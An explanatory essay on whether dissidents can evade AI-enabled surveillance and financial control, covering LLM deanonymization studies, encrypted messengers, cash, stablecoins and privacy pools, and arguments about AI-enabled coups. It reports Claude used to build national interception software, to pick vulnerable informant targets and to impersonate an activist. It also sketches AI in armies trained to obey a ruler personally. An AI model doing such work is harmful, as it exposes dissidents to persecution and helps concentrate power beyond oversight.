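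These apps have had poor security when people needed it. Protesters in Hong Kong took up Bridgefy in 2019, and in 2020 Martin Albrecht and colleagues showed that an attacker could read its private messages, impersonate users, track them and shut down the whole network with a single message. Bridgefy then adopted Signal's encryption protocol, but a 2022 follow-up study still found serious flaws. Within days of Bitchat's release, a researcher showed that an attacker could pose as one of a user's trusted contacts, and Dorsey added a warning that the app had not had a security review. Developers can fix faults like these, but it is harder to hide that someone is using the app, because a phone has to keep signalling to nearby phones, and a police officer in the crowd can pick up those signals too.

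## What can AI find out without watching the network?

Suppose Ana's Tor connection works, and she uses it to complain about her hospital on a public forum under a false name. Her phone company learns nothing about the posts. But anyone can read them, and her government can film her in the street and look up where she has used her bank card. Police have always been able to identify someone from such traces if they put a detective on the case for long enough, but most people were safe because there were too few detectives.

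### Putting a name to a false name

A detective would note what the posts reveal about their author, look for people who fit, and check the most likely ones. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models for each of these steps in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In Ana's case, a model would summarise the clues in her posts, such as night shifts, a daughter who has just started school and a grievance about one car park. Software turns the summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers. It uses these to pick perhaps 100 close matches from a large set of profiles. A model then chooses the best fit from the 100, or rejects them all. A stronger model compares the chosen profile with Ana's and gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores any answer below a chosen score.

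To test this on people whose accounts they could already identify, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links from the forum accounts. The system then had to match each LinkedIn profile to the same person's forum account. When it chose among 1,000 accounts, it found the right one for 68 percent of people, and 90 percent of the matches it made were correct. Among 89,000 accounts, it found 55 percent. An older technique, which researchers had once used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1 percent.

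Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' histories in two and had the system match the halves. Using only opinions about films, it matched 8.5 percent of users at 90 percent precision. Among users who had discussed ten or more of the same films in both halves, it matched 48 percent, so people who say more are much easier to find.

These tests probably overstate how well the system works, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying very hard to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a dissident's public and secret accounts would. In most of the tests, everyone also had a match to find. The researchers calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision. But to do so, it could make a false match for no more than about one person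 in a million, and they had tested it on only 5,000 people without a match, too few to show that false matches are so rare.

The researchers also used real interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. An AI agent with web search tried to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names right and two wrong, but they had to check by hand and could not be certain. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

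Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this uncertainty by generating 822 artificial interviews from web pages about real people, so that they knew every answer. The best systems identified 47 to 48 percent of the subjects. Two of these systems used models that anyone can download, so a government could run them without a foreign company's permission. But the subjects had all held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and had matching websites. In all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which covers other workers as well as scientists, Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4 percent. This rate is probably closer to what ordinary people would face, though it leaves out any correct guesses that Wen and Li could not verify.

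The newest models can sometimes identify the author of a text without searching. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a single new Reddit comment and asked who had written it. It gave the right username for 31 percent of the comments. The figure was 69 percent for people with more than 500 posts in the same part of Reddit over the previous year, and 2 percent for people with none. The model seems to recognise people whose writing was in its training data. Its stated confidence is also a fair guide to whether it is right, since 87 percent of the answers it gave with at least 25 percent confidence were correct.

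A model trained on the public internet has something like the Romanian police's file of typewriter samples, but it covers people who post a lot, and nobody had to register a sample. If Ana wrote an unsigned leaflet, the model might connect it with her forum account, but the police would still have to use clues in her posts to link the account to her. If she had never posted anything, they would probably learn little from the leaflet about who wrote it.

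### Joining the records

On the evening of the strike meeting, a camera at the tram stop films Ana's face, a phone mast records her phone, and she pays by bank card at a café near the union office. Face recognition software converts her picture to a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among lists made from identity-card photographs. In many countries people have to show an identity card to get a phone number or a bank account, so all three records lead to the same person. A database can list them by time under Ana's name, along with everything she bought that week, and can then be searched for other hospital workers who were nearby.

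Records without names can also be combined to identify a person. Suppose Ana uses a SIM card registered to someone else. Of the 5,000 phones near her hospital on a working day, one in 100 spends the night near her flat. That leaves 50 phones, and if one in 50 of those stops at her daughter's school in the morning, the police have found hers. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which four points of time and place singled out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Language models help when the records are sparse or messy. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents were given the old Netflix problem with very few ratings for each customer and recovered 79 percent of the identities, compared with 56 percent for the traditional method.

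The police platform in Xinjiang joins records from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints in this way. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that its rules treated people as suspicious if they used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided the front door, or used any of 51 network tools, including VPNs and WhatsApp. The platform therefore counts the use of an exit option against a person. According to a leaked police bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to detention camps, which they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

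In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. Glukhin said the officers told him that face recognition cameras had spotted him. A court fined him for demonstrating without notice. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using face recognition on him had violated his privacy (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). Encryption could not have helped him, because he protested in public and other people posted the pictures, but a mask might have.

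Building a system to intercept a whole country's mobile communications used to take a team of engineers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to write software that intercepts communications on all of the country's mobile networks and compiles dossiers. Anthropic banned the account. The authorities then ran the platform on their own machines with other models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

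### What it costs to read everyone's messages

WhatsApp reported in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day for some two billion users, or about 50 each. If a message has ten words, each person writes 500 words a day. At that rate, a country the size of East Germany, which had about 16.4 million people, would produce about 8.2 billion words a day.

Desai and colleagues paid $27 to have GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, assess 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, or about $36 per million words. At that price, reading the whole country's messages would cost roughly $295,000 a day, or less than two cents per citizen, and $108 million a year.

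The same work would take about 78,000 people reading on every day of the year, if each read 250 words a minute for seven hours, or 105,000 words a day. That is nearly as many as the Stasi's whole regular staff, who also had other duties. At $20,000 a year per officer, the money spent on the AI would pay for only 5,400 officers.

The estimate could be several times too high or too low. Desai and colleagues asked the model to judge who had written a text and explain its reasons, which takes longer than marking a message as political or harmless. But "see you there at six" means nothing without the messages before it, so the model might have to read many messages more than once. A cheaper model could do the first pass. If it cost a tenth as much and sent 1 percent of the messages to the better model, the bill would fall to about $12 million a year.

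Some states already work this way on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that a Chinese office that collects intelligence on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit had Claude go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

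The calculation assumes that the government has the messages, which it does if people use a national messenger such as Russia's Max. If Ana and her friends use Signal, the police still need one of their phones or an informer, and either costs more than two cents. So end-to-end encryption is more valuable now that AI can read messages cheaply than it was when officers had to read everything themselves.

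### What stays expensive

A model that has read 8.2 billion words will flag some innocent people. Suppose it wrongly flags one person in 1,000 each day, or 16,400 people, and an officer needs two hours to clear each of them. That is 32,800 hours of work a day, enough for about 6,600 officers working five-day weeks, who would cost more than the AI. The regime could have a model do the first check as well, or it could skip the checking and punish everyone on the list. Xinjiang's police came close to skipping the checks, and as a result they detained people who had done nothing.

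Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't solve this problem, because real threats are as rare as readers of a strike guide on Tor. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate searches a million people for ten threats and wrongly flags about 10,000. They go too far in saying that no amount of computing can change the arithmetic. A system that made a hundredth as many errors would flag about 100 innocent people, and the police could visit them all in a week. Their argument is stronger when the police want to know who will protest next month. A model trained on past protesters can't detect a decision nobody has made yet, and neither could the Stasi. Prediction is even harder once people know which behaviour attracts attention.

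Arrests also require staff. Officers have to fetch, question and guard each suspect, and a single guard post needs four or five people to cover it day and night. Xinjiang advertised more than 100,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017, while it was building up its platform. In other parts of China, police departments hired somewhat fewer people after buying face recognition, so the software may replace watchers more easily than it replaces guards.

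A government can sometimes punish people without arresting them. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to travel or enter many buildings. In 2022, customers of several failing rural banks in Henan tried to travel to a protest over their frozen savings. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red, which kept them from travelling without police having to stop them at the station.

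Informers are harder to assess. No software could have replaced "Jacob", the informer who worked as a photographer for a Polish underground weekly. But people who know each other only online may trust a machine. An Iranian exile opposition group instructed an AI agent to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts from a clone of his account. As far as Anthropic could tell, his contacts did not notice. An operator working in China's interests, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and picked out people who were short of money or separated from their families. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone agreed to inform. Still, a group that admits strangers after a few weeks of friendly messages can now expect far more infiltrators than one police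 force could have supplied. Groups that meet in person at a member's home are about as hard to infiltrate as they were in 1982.

### Tools to confuse the watchers

Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, want machine-learning researchers to build more defences against this kind of surveillance. They propose methods that let an institution learn about a population without learning much about anyone in it, and explanations of automated decisions that are reliable enough for a court to use. They also want tools that citizens can use directly against surveillance, such as phone software that scrambles faces in pictures, or clothing and accessories that mislead cameras.

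Differential privacy is the best-developed method for institutions. It adds randomness to data so that one person's record barely affects the result. Suppose a city wants to know how many people visited the main square. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it tosses again and answers yes or no at random. If a share p of people went, the share of yes answers will be p/2 + 1/4. When 40 percent of phones answer yes, the city can work out that about 30 percent went. But if only 1 percent went, a particular yes has a 3 percent chance of coming from someone who did, so it is nearly useless to the police.

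This works only if the system's designer wants it to, and a government trying to identify the people in the square will leave out the coin flip. Barez and colleagues concede that determined authorities can force people to hand over data when it is collected. Their methods would help most earlier, in democracies and in companies that hold records a later government might seize.

Tools for citizens don't need the government's cooperation, but Barez and colleagues admit that these tools invite an arms race. A pattern that fools today's face recognition may fail after the next update, and the state may respond with heavier surveillance. The tools also leave protection to individuals, and the people with the least money and skill may benefit least. Barez and colleagues reply that a tool can help without working perfectly, because errors make repression more expensive and give defendants something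 to argue in court. The cost of checking false alarms supports their point about expense. If the tools doubled the number of false alarms in the earlier example, the regime would need another 6,600 officers to check them, at $130 million a year.

The police, however, can store a picture and run better software on it years later, so a disguise worn in 2026 also has to fool the software of 2036, much as an encrypted message has to withstand later attacks. A cloth mask holds up better than a pattern meant to confuse the software, because it covers part of the face. It also hides its wearer among other people in masks, whereas the "dazzle" make-up that some Russian activists have used to confuse cameras makes them easy for a policeman to spot.

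People who write under false names can have an AI rewrite their posts. When Desai and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the share of Reddit comments that Claude Opus 5.5 could attribute fell from 17 to 10 percent. The share changed much less for short stories and research papers, probably because rewriting alters a person's style but keeps the subject. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect when used on people's requests to chatbots.

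In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a plain-language summary of the earlier paper, Lermen recommends that platforms make it harder to download users' posts in bulk. Lermen also advises users to assume that AI could identify them from their posts if a team of clever investigators could. If Ana followed this advice, she would have to stop mentioning the car park, which she had gone on the forum to complain about.

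## Can cash or decentralised finance keep money out of a regime's reach?

Ana paid for her coffee near the union office by bank card, so there is a record that she was there on the evening of the strike meeting. Suppose she now wants to give 50 dollars to nurses who lost their jobs over the strike, and the government has banned the committee that collects for them. She can hand over banknotes, use her bank's app, or pay in a state-issued digital currency. She can also send a stablecoin, a blockchain token that keeps the value of a currency, usually because a company holds reserves behind it. Or she can use a privacy pool, a program that mixes many people's tokens so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits.

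| Way of paying | Who can see the gift | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Ana, the collector and anyone watching them | Someone who catches them with it |
| Bank app | Both banks, and any agency that can demand their records | Either bank, or the government through them |
| State digital currency | The central bank and the bank that runs the wallet | The same two |
| Stablecoin | Anyone in the world, as a transfer between two addresses | The company that issues it, and the exchanges that turn it into local money |
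| Privacy pool | Anyone can see a deposit and a withdrawal, but not directly that they belong together | Exchanges, the pool's own screening, and whoever controls the website or the internet |

### Fifty dollars in notes

Ana's payment is complete when she hands the collector a note. The collector doesn't need a bank to confirm that the money was hers, so nobody has to record her name, and no official can reverse the payment remotely. Notes carry serial numbers, and a cash machine could log which ones it gave her, but the police would have to find the same note after it had changed hands. They are more likely to learn something from the bank's record of her withdrawal or a camera outside the collector's flat. Better software makes those traces easier to use, but it can't recover a payment that nobody recorded.

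Cash is hard to send over long distances. To get money to Ana, her cousin abroad would need a courier, or a broker whose partner in Ana's city pays her and settles up with the broker later. Large sums are also heavy. A million dollars weighs about 10 kilograms in hundreds and 200 kilograms in fives. Cash also loses value when prices rise. At 40 percent inflation, roughly Iran's rate in late 2025, it loses more than a quarter of its buying power in a year.

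A government can also cancel its notes. On the evening of 8 November 2016 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, 86 percent of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People had until the end of December to deposit them in a bank. The government hoped that people with undeclared wealth wouldn't risk depositing it, but about 99 percent of the notes came back. An underground group holding those notes would have had to choose between losing its savings and explaining them to a bank. Cancelling notes is risky for the ruler too, because it hurts supporters as well as opponents. Burma's military ruler, Ne Win, made more than half the country's money worthless in September 1987. Students rioted within days, and a much larger uprising followed in 1988.

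Most governments don't need such drastic measures, because people are giving up cash on their own. Shoppers in the euro area used it for 79 percent of purchases in 2016 and 52 percent in 2024, according to the European Central Bank. In Sweden the share is about one in ten. As people use less cash, fewer machines dispense it, fewer shops take it, and a nurse who withdraws a week's pay in notes becomes easier to notice.

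Some countries have passed laws to slow this decline. Hungary added a right to pay in cash to its constitution in April 2025. Swiss voters approved a constitutional guarantee of the cash supply in March 2026, though it doesn't oblige shops to accept cash. A New York State law that took effect the same month stops most shops from refusing it. The European Union, however, will ban cash payments above 10,000 euros to businesses from July 2027.

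These laws mainly protect cash from shops and banks that find it a nuisance. Hungary's amendment shows that they may do little to restrain a government, because it also strengthened the legal basis for banning Pride marches. A month earlier, parliament had let police use face recognition to identify people at banned marches. People could still give cash to the organisers without being recorded, but they could not count on marching unrecorded.

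### Bank apps and frozen accounts

If Ana uses her bank's app, both banks record her name, the recipient, the amount and the time. A banned committee probably wouldn't keep an account in its own name, so suppose one of its members collects the money in hers. If sixty nurses from one hospital each send 50 dollars to her account within a week, the pattern is easy to find. The officer who watched Tor traffic had to guess which visits were to the strike guide, but bank records already name the sender and the recipient.

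Card payments also leave lasting records. In 2020 many Belarusians gave small sums by card to funds that helped injured and sacked protesters. Human-rights groups report that the security service later summoned donors and offered to drop the matter if they paid money to a state institution, often ten times what they had given to the funds.

A government can freeze an account more quickly than it can prosecute the owner. In October 2020 young Nigerians protested against a violent police unit, SARS. The Feminist Coalition, a group of women who paid for protesters' food, medical care and lawyers, lost the use of its bank account and card-payment page within days, so it asked for bitcoin. It raised about 148 million naira, nearly $390,000, perhaps two fifths of it in bitcoin. The protests ended after soldiers shot at demonstrators in Lagos on 20 October. The central bank then obtained a court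 order that froze the accounts of 20 people and organisations linked to the protests. In February 2021 it told banks to close the accounts of customers who traded cryptocurrency, a rule it kept until December 2023. Bitcoin kept the donations coming, but it did not protect the savings that protesters held in Nigerian banks.

Democracies can also freeze protesters' bank accounts. In February 2022 Canadian truckers and their supporters blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings to protest Covid rules. The government declared an emergency on 14 February. It ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, with no court order required, and protected the banks from lawsuits. The banks froze about 280 accounts holding some 8 million Canadian dollars, and released most of them within about ten days, after police cleared the streets.

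Supporters had also given about 21 bitcoin, then worth around $900,000. Volunteers got most of it to the drivers, though police sent the wallet addresses to exchanges and a court order froze some of the rest.

In January 2024 a federal judge, Richard Mosley, ruled that there had been no national emergency. He also faulted the government for not requiring "some objective standard" before banks froze accounts, meadowlakeNOW reports. An appeal court agreed in January 2026. It found that freezing accounts and sharing customers' information breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The ruling may restrain the next Canadian government that wants to freeze protesters' accounts, but it came almost four years after the truckers had gone home. Ana couldn't expect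 even a late ruling like this in a country without independent courts.

### A currency the central bank can see

If Ana paid in something like the digital yuan, which China began testing in 2020, her gift would pass through a system the state runs. The central bank has promised "managed anonymity". The simplest wallet needed only a phone number and could pay up to 2,000 yuan at a time, enough for a gift of 50 dollars. It hides the buyer's name from the shop but not from the state, because people in China have to show identity papers to get a phone number.

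The currency can also carry conditions. In an early trial in Shenzhen, the city gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each, which expired after about a week. The trial was meant to promote the currency, but the same technique could restrict what people buy, or where.

China moved the digital yuan further from cash on 1 January 2026, when it became a form of deposit money (Xinhua, *China to enhance digital yuan management with deposit features starting 2026*, 2025). Banks now pay interest on it and count it on their balance sheets (Caixin Global, *Digital yuan overhaul targets mass adoption, cross-border use*, 2026). This should make it more attractive to savers, who had little reason to move money into it from ordinary accounts.

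Xin reports in *China to launch next-generation digital yuan framework in 2026* that by the end of November 2025 people and companies had made 3.48 billion digital yuan payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan, and individuals had opened about 230 million wallets through the official app. Even if individuals had made every payment, that would be only about 15 per wallet in more than five years. Chinese payment apps such as Alipay and WeChat Pay handle more than a trillion payments a year. The average digital yuan payment was about 4,800 yuan, or nearly $700, so much of the value probably came from companies and public bodies.

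The Human Rights Foundation's *China CBDC Tracker* objects to calling the digital yuan a pilot, since it is largely open to the public. That is fair, but the digital yuan has so far added little to what the Chinese state can see, because payments through the big apps already pass through a clearing house that the central bank set up. A central bank digital currency would reveal more in a country where many private companies handle payments and the government has to ask each of them for records, and it would reveal the most if that country also let cash disappear.

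### Tokens on a public ledger

To use decentralised finance, Ana needs a wallet, which is an app that holds a secret key. The app derives an address from the key, a long string of letters and numbers that works like an account number. To pay the committee, she signs a transfer with her key and sends it to the network, whose computers check the signature and add the payment to a ledger that anyone can read. Nobody asks her name, and no bank has to approve. (The signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum use 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind that the warnings of December 2026 may concern.)

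If Ana holds ether, Ethereum's own currency, and the committee wants dollars, she can trade through an exchange contract, a program on the blockchain that holds a stock of two tokens. A common type keeps the two amounts multiplied together constant. Suppose it holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollars in stablecoins, a product of 20 million. To take out 50 dollars, Ana has to put in enough ether to restore the product:

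(100 + e) × 199,950 = 20,000,000, so e is about 0.025006.

At the starting price of 2,000 dollars per ether, she would have paid 0.025 ether, so she loses almost nothing apart from fees. Someone who took 100,000 dollars from the same contract would have to put in 100 ether, twice the amount at the starting price. The contract therefore suits small payments, and large ones only if other people have deposited a lot. Those depositors earn the fees, and no company has to run the trade.

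Companies still control several steps around it. Ana's salary arrives in local money, and the sacked nurses have to pay rent in local money, so somebody has to convert at both ends. People usually do this at an exchange, which asks for identity papers as a bank does. ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean-up claims left out key crime stats* describes how exchanges buy software from Chainalysis and its competitors to work out who owns the addresses their customers deal with. Ana could buy tokens from a private trader instead, but she would have to trust a stranger, and paying him by bank transfer would leave a record.

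The company behind a stablecoin can also freeze tokens at any address. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, had frozen more than $1.5 billion on Ethereum by August 2025, according to *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). But at least 7.3 percent of the targeted USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze until then, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). Ana's government can't order a foreign company to freeze the nurses' committee's tokens, but it can ask. Tether says it cooperates with police in dozens of countries, so the outcome depends largely on whether the company believes that the committee finances terrorism.

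Most people reach decentralised finance programs through an ordinary website. The site's owner can shut out visitors from a given country, and a government can block the site. During an internet shutdown like Iran's, hardly anyone can reach the network.

### Finding Ana on the ledger

A Bitcoin wallet often spends money from several addresses at once. Suppose Ana received 30 dollars' worth of bitcoin at one address and 40 at another. To give 50, her wallet spends both, sends 50 to the committee and returns 20 to her at a new address. An investigator can infer from this payment that one person owned both starting addresses, since it took both keys to sign, and that the new address probably belongs to the same person. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes these rules as the basis of most address clustering. If an exchange knows who owns any one address in the cluster, the investigator can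 link that name to all of them.

A single payment that combines several people's money can cause the rules for grouping Bitcoin addresses by owner to merge strangers into one cluster, as *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The paper proposes a neural network that learns which addresses behave alike and flags suspicious mergers.

Outsiders can seldom check the accuracy of such tools, but police seizures sometimes make it possible. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's findings with the seized records of two illegal markets and a mixer, a service that shuffles customers' bitcoin. Chainalysis was between 24.5 and 94.9 percent accurate, and fewer than 0.5 percent of its attributions were false positives, so it missed a great deal in some cases but seldom identified the wrong service.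 This is a much better record than that of a system flagging Tor users at a low base rate. However, a market with thousands of customers leaves far more evidence than Ana's single gift.

Machine learning has had less success at following money through a mixer, at least when researchers could check the answers. *Beyond the Blend* (de Haan, 2025) used seized records from the same mixer, Bestmixer, that linked deposits to withdrawals. The best model used a customer's payments before mixing to predict which of five patterns the money would follow afterwards. It was right 48 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. An investigator could use this to decide which leads to try first, but not to identify a recipient.

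*Tracing Your Account* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer on Ethereum. Its system, GradWATCH, found 85 percent of the pairs of accounts with the same owner, and 95 percent of the pairs it flagged were correct. But nobody had confirmed who owned the accounts. The answers used for scoring came mostly from older rules of thumb, such as similar fees or a short gap between deposit and withdrawal, so the test partly measured how well the system had learned those rules. GradWATCH also wrongly flagged 17 percent of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, an officer who compared Ana's deposit with 1,000 withdrawals, only one of them hers, would have about 170 false leads.

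### Losing the trail in a pool

Tornado Cash hides the link between deposits and withdrawals by pooling deposits of the same size. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, along with a code made from a secret number. Later she withdraws 1 ether to a new address by giving a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The program also records a one-time marker so that she can't withdraw the same deposit twice. If 5,000 people have deposited, any of them might be the person withdrawing.

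Railgun, a newer system, accepts any amount and lets users pay one another inside the pool. Ana could deposit 50 dollars and transfer it to the committee without anyone seeing the transfer. Her deposit would still be public, so the police could list her among the pool's users, much as a phone company can list customers who connect to Tor.

Some Tornado Cash users make their own withdrawals traceable. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, linked between 5.1 and 12.6 percent of withdrawals to deposits on three blockchains, because users had withdrawn to the address they deposited from or had sent money directly between their deposit and withdrawal addresses. The share rose to as much as 34.7 percent when they also matched each deposit with the next withdrawal, though they call this rule speculative.

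Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, linked 17.65 percent of the Railgun withdrawals they studied. Only the links based on address reuse, which account for 6.1 percent, are certain. Half of the people who reused an address withdrew their money within a day of depositing it. The researchers also searched for deposits from the previous 30 days that added up to the amount of a withdrawal. This search reduced the typical withdrawal's anonymity by 3.42 bits, which is like shrinking the pool of possible sources to about an eleventh of its size.

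Even careful users lose some anonymity. Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Anonymity Gap*, examined 186,356 withdrawals from Railgun and a similar system, Hinkal, using only what the programs make public. If someone withdraws a rare token, for example, only people who have deposited that token can be the source. Together, such clues cut the average number of possible sources by 40 to 59 percent, compared with counting every earlier depositor. About 2 percent of withdrawals had ten or fewer possible source addresses left, and 1,228 had only one.

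So published methods leave most withdrawals unlinked. But police could add records from exchanges and phone companies, and because the ledger is permanent, they can try again whenever the methods improve.

Governments have gone after the pools more directly. In August 2022 the United States Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because thieves, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it. Its website went offline, the code-sharing site GitHub removed its code, and Circle froze the USDC in its contracts. The program kept running because nobody could switch it off, but daily transactions on its two versions fell by 97 and 91 percent, according to a Cambridge analysis that Guo and colleagues cite. Tornado Cash still handled more than $2 billion while the sanctions lasted, and attackers used it in nearly four fifths of 60 security incidents on Ethereum in that period. Cautious users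 seem to have left while thieves stayed, so anyone else who uses it has a smaller and more suspicious-looking crowd to hide in.

In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that a program nobody can alter isn't property that the Treasury can sanction, and the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Prosecutions of developers continued. A Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*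 (2026), the judge still has to decide whether to acquit him of the licensing charge, which carries up to five years. In November 2025 American courts sentenced the two developers of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer, to five and four years in prison after they pleaded guilty. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a law to protect people who only write code. Without one, new pools will probably come from developers who are anonymous, who live beyond the reach of American courts, or who screen their users.

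Some privacy systems screen the money they handle. *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* (2024), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, Jacob Illum of Chainalysis and colleagues, proposed a pool whose users could prove that their money came from an approved set of deposits without showing which deposit was theirs. The company 0xbow launched such a system, Privacy Pools, in March 2025. It held only about $9.4 million from some 7,800 deposits by mid-2026, and only deposits that 0xbow approves can be withdrawn privately, according to L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools*. Railgun also blocks money from listed addresses.

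Whether the pool protects Ana depends on who writes the list. If the list contains only the addresses of known thieves, she can hide among honest users without sheltering criminals. But if her government persuades other states to list the nurses' committee as a terrorist organisation, the pool could shut the committee out.

### Money for the opposition, and for the ruler

Belarus's exiled opposition used bitcoin to get money past the banks. BYSOL, a fund that Belarusians abroad set up in August 2020, sent it to people who had lost their jobs for striking or refusing orders, and the recipients sold it for local money. The fund reportedly paid out about $500,000 within roughly a month, in grants of up to 1,500 euros. That would have supported about 300 people, while the country's biggest factories each employed thousands. The money arrived, but it reached too few people to keep the strikes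 going.

Myanmar's parallel government, which politicians formed after the 2021 coup, has tried to build a whole financial system. In November 2021 it began selling bonds to supporters, mostly abroad, and raised $6.3 million on the first day. It adopted Tether's stablecoin as an official currency the next month and later launched its own payment app, NUGPay. The army threatened bond buyers with long prison terms and arrested people who had sent small gifts through ordinary mobile wallets. The money has helped sustain a resistance that is still fighting, which the Belarusian fund could not do. But the army was earning around a billion dollars a year from gas exports, and the parallel government also depended on brokers, taxes and foreign bank accounts.

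In Iran, ordinary people and the state use the same tokens. Millions of Iranians hold cryptocurrency, largely because the rial keeps losing value. This exposes them to attacks meant for the government. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, hackers linked to Israel destroyed about $90 million belonging to Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange. The government benefits from cryptocurrency too. The tracing company Elliptic reported in January 2026 that Iran's central bank had acquired at least $507 million in USDT, apparently to support the rial and pay for trade despite sanctions. Chainalysis estimated that addresses linked to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful armed force, received more than $3 billion in 2025. Russia has a rouble stablecoin for trade under sanctions, and the FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.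 Unlike most dissidents, a government can also employ specialists to handle its tokens.

Holding savings in stablecoins may put more pressure on a ruler than donating them. If millions of households sell rials for USDT, they can push the rial down a lot. The Iranian authorities evidently worried about this, because in September 2025 they limited each person to buying $5,000 in stablecoins a year and holding $10,000. The rial's collapse that December set off the protests that led to the January blackout, though sanctions, war and bad policy had caused most of the fall. Chainalysis saw Iranians move unusual amounts of bitcoin from exchanges into their own wallets until the internet went down on 8 January. This protected the bitcoin from a government order to an exchange to freeze it, but most of them couldn't spend it until the connection came back.

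## Do exit options still matter if rulers no longer need most people?

Iranians who swap rials for stablecoins put pressure on their government because it has to pay soldiers and suppliers in a currency they will accept, and Ana's strike puts pressure on the hospital because it needs nurses. A ruler who could do without people's work, taxes and military service would have less reason to care if people withheld them, however well they hid their money and messages.

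*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case that AI could free rulers from needing most people. It argues that governments serve people partly because people vote and protest, but perhaps more because governments can't function without them. Workers pay the taxes, officials decide how strictly to apply the law, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. As AI takes over these jobs, the pressure on governments to serve people fades, even if nobody seizes power.

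*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) reviews research on why elites shared power. Rulers could raise mass armies more easily if they offered political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return. Later, industrialists wanted educated workers. The timing of the suffrage laws is weaker evidence for this bargaining explanation than it looks, because wars also toppled governments. Germany's universal suffrage of 1918, for example, came out of a defeat and a revolution. But even if bargaining explains only some cases, it is a reason to worry about rulers who no longer need most people.

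In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued that everyone has labour to sell, and that a government can lock up a worker but can't take her labour and use it without her. If AI could do anything of economic value, she said, most people would have nothing left to bargain with. A small group could also carry out projects that most people would find abhorrent, because it would no longer need their help.

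Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden applied this idea to the use of force in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coup plotters have always had to persuade soldiers and officials to cooperate. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state might instead have the AI systems in the army and the ministries trained to obey him personally, and later cancel an election.

### When a machine can work the farm

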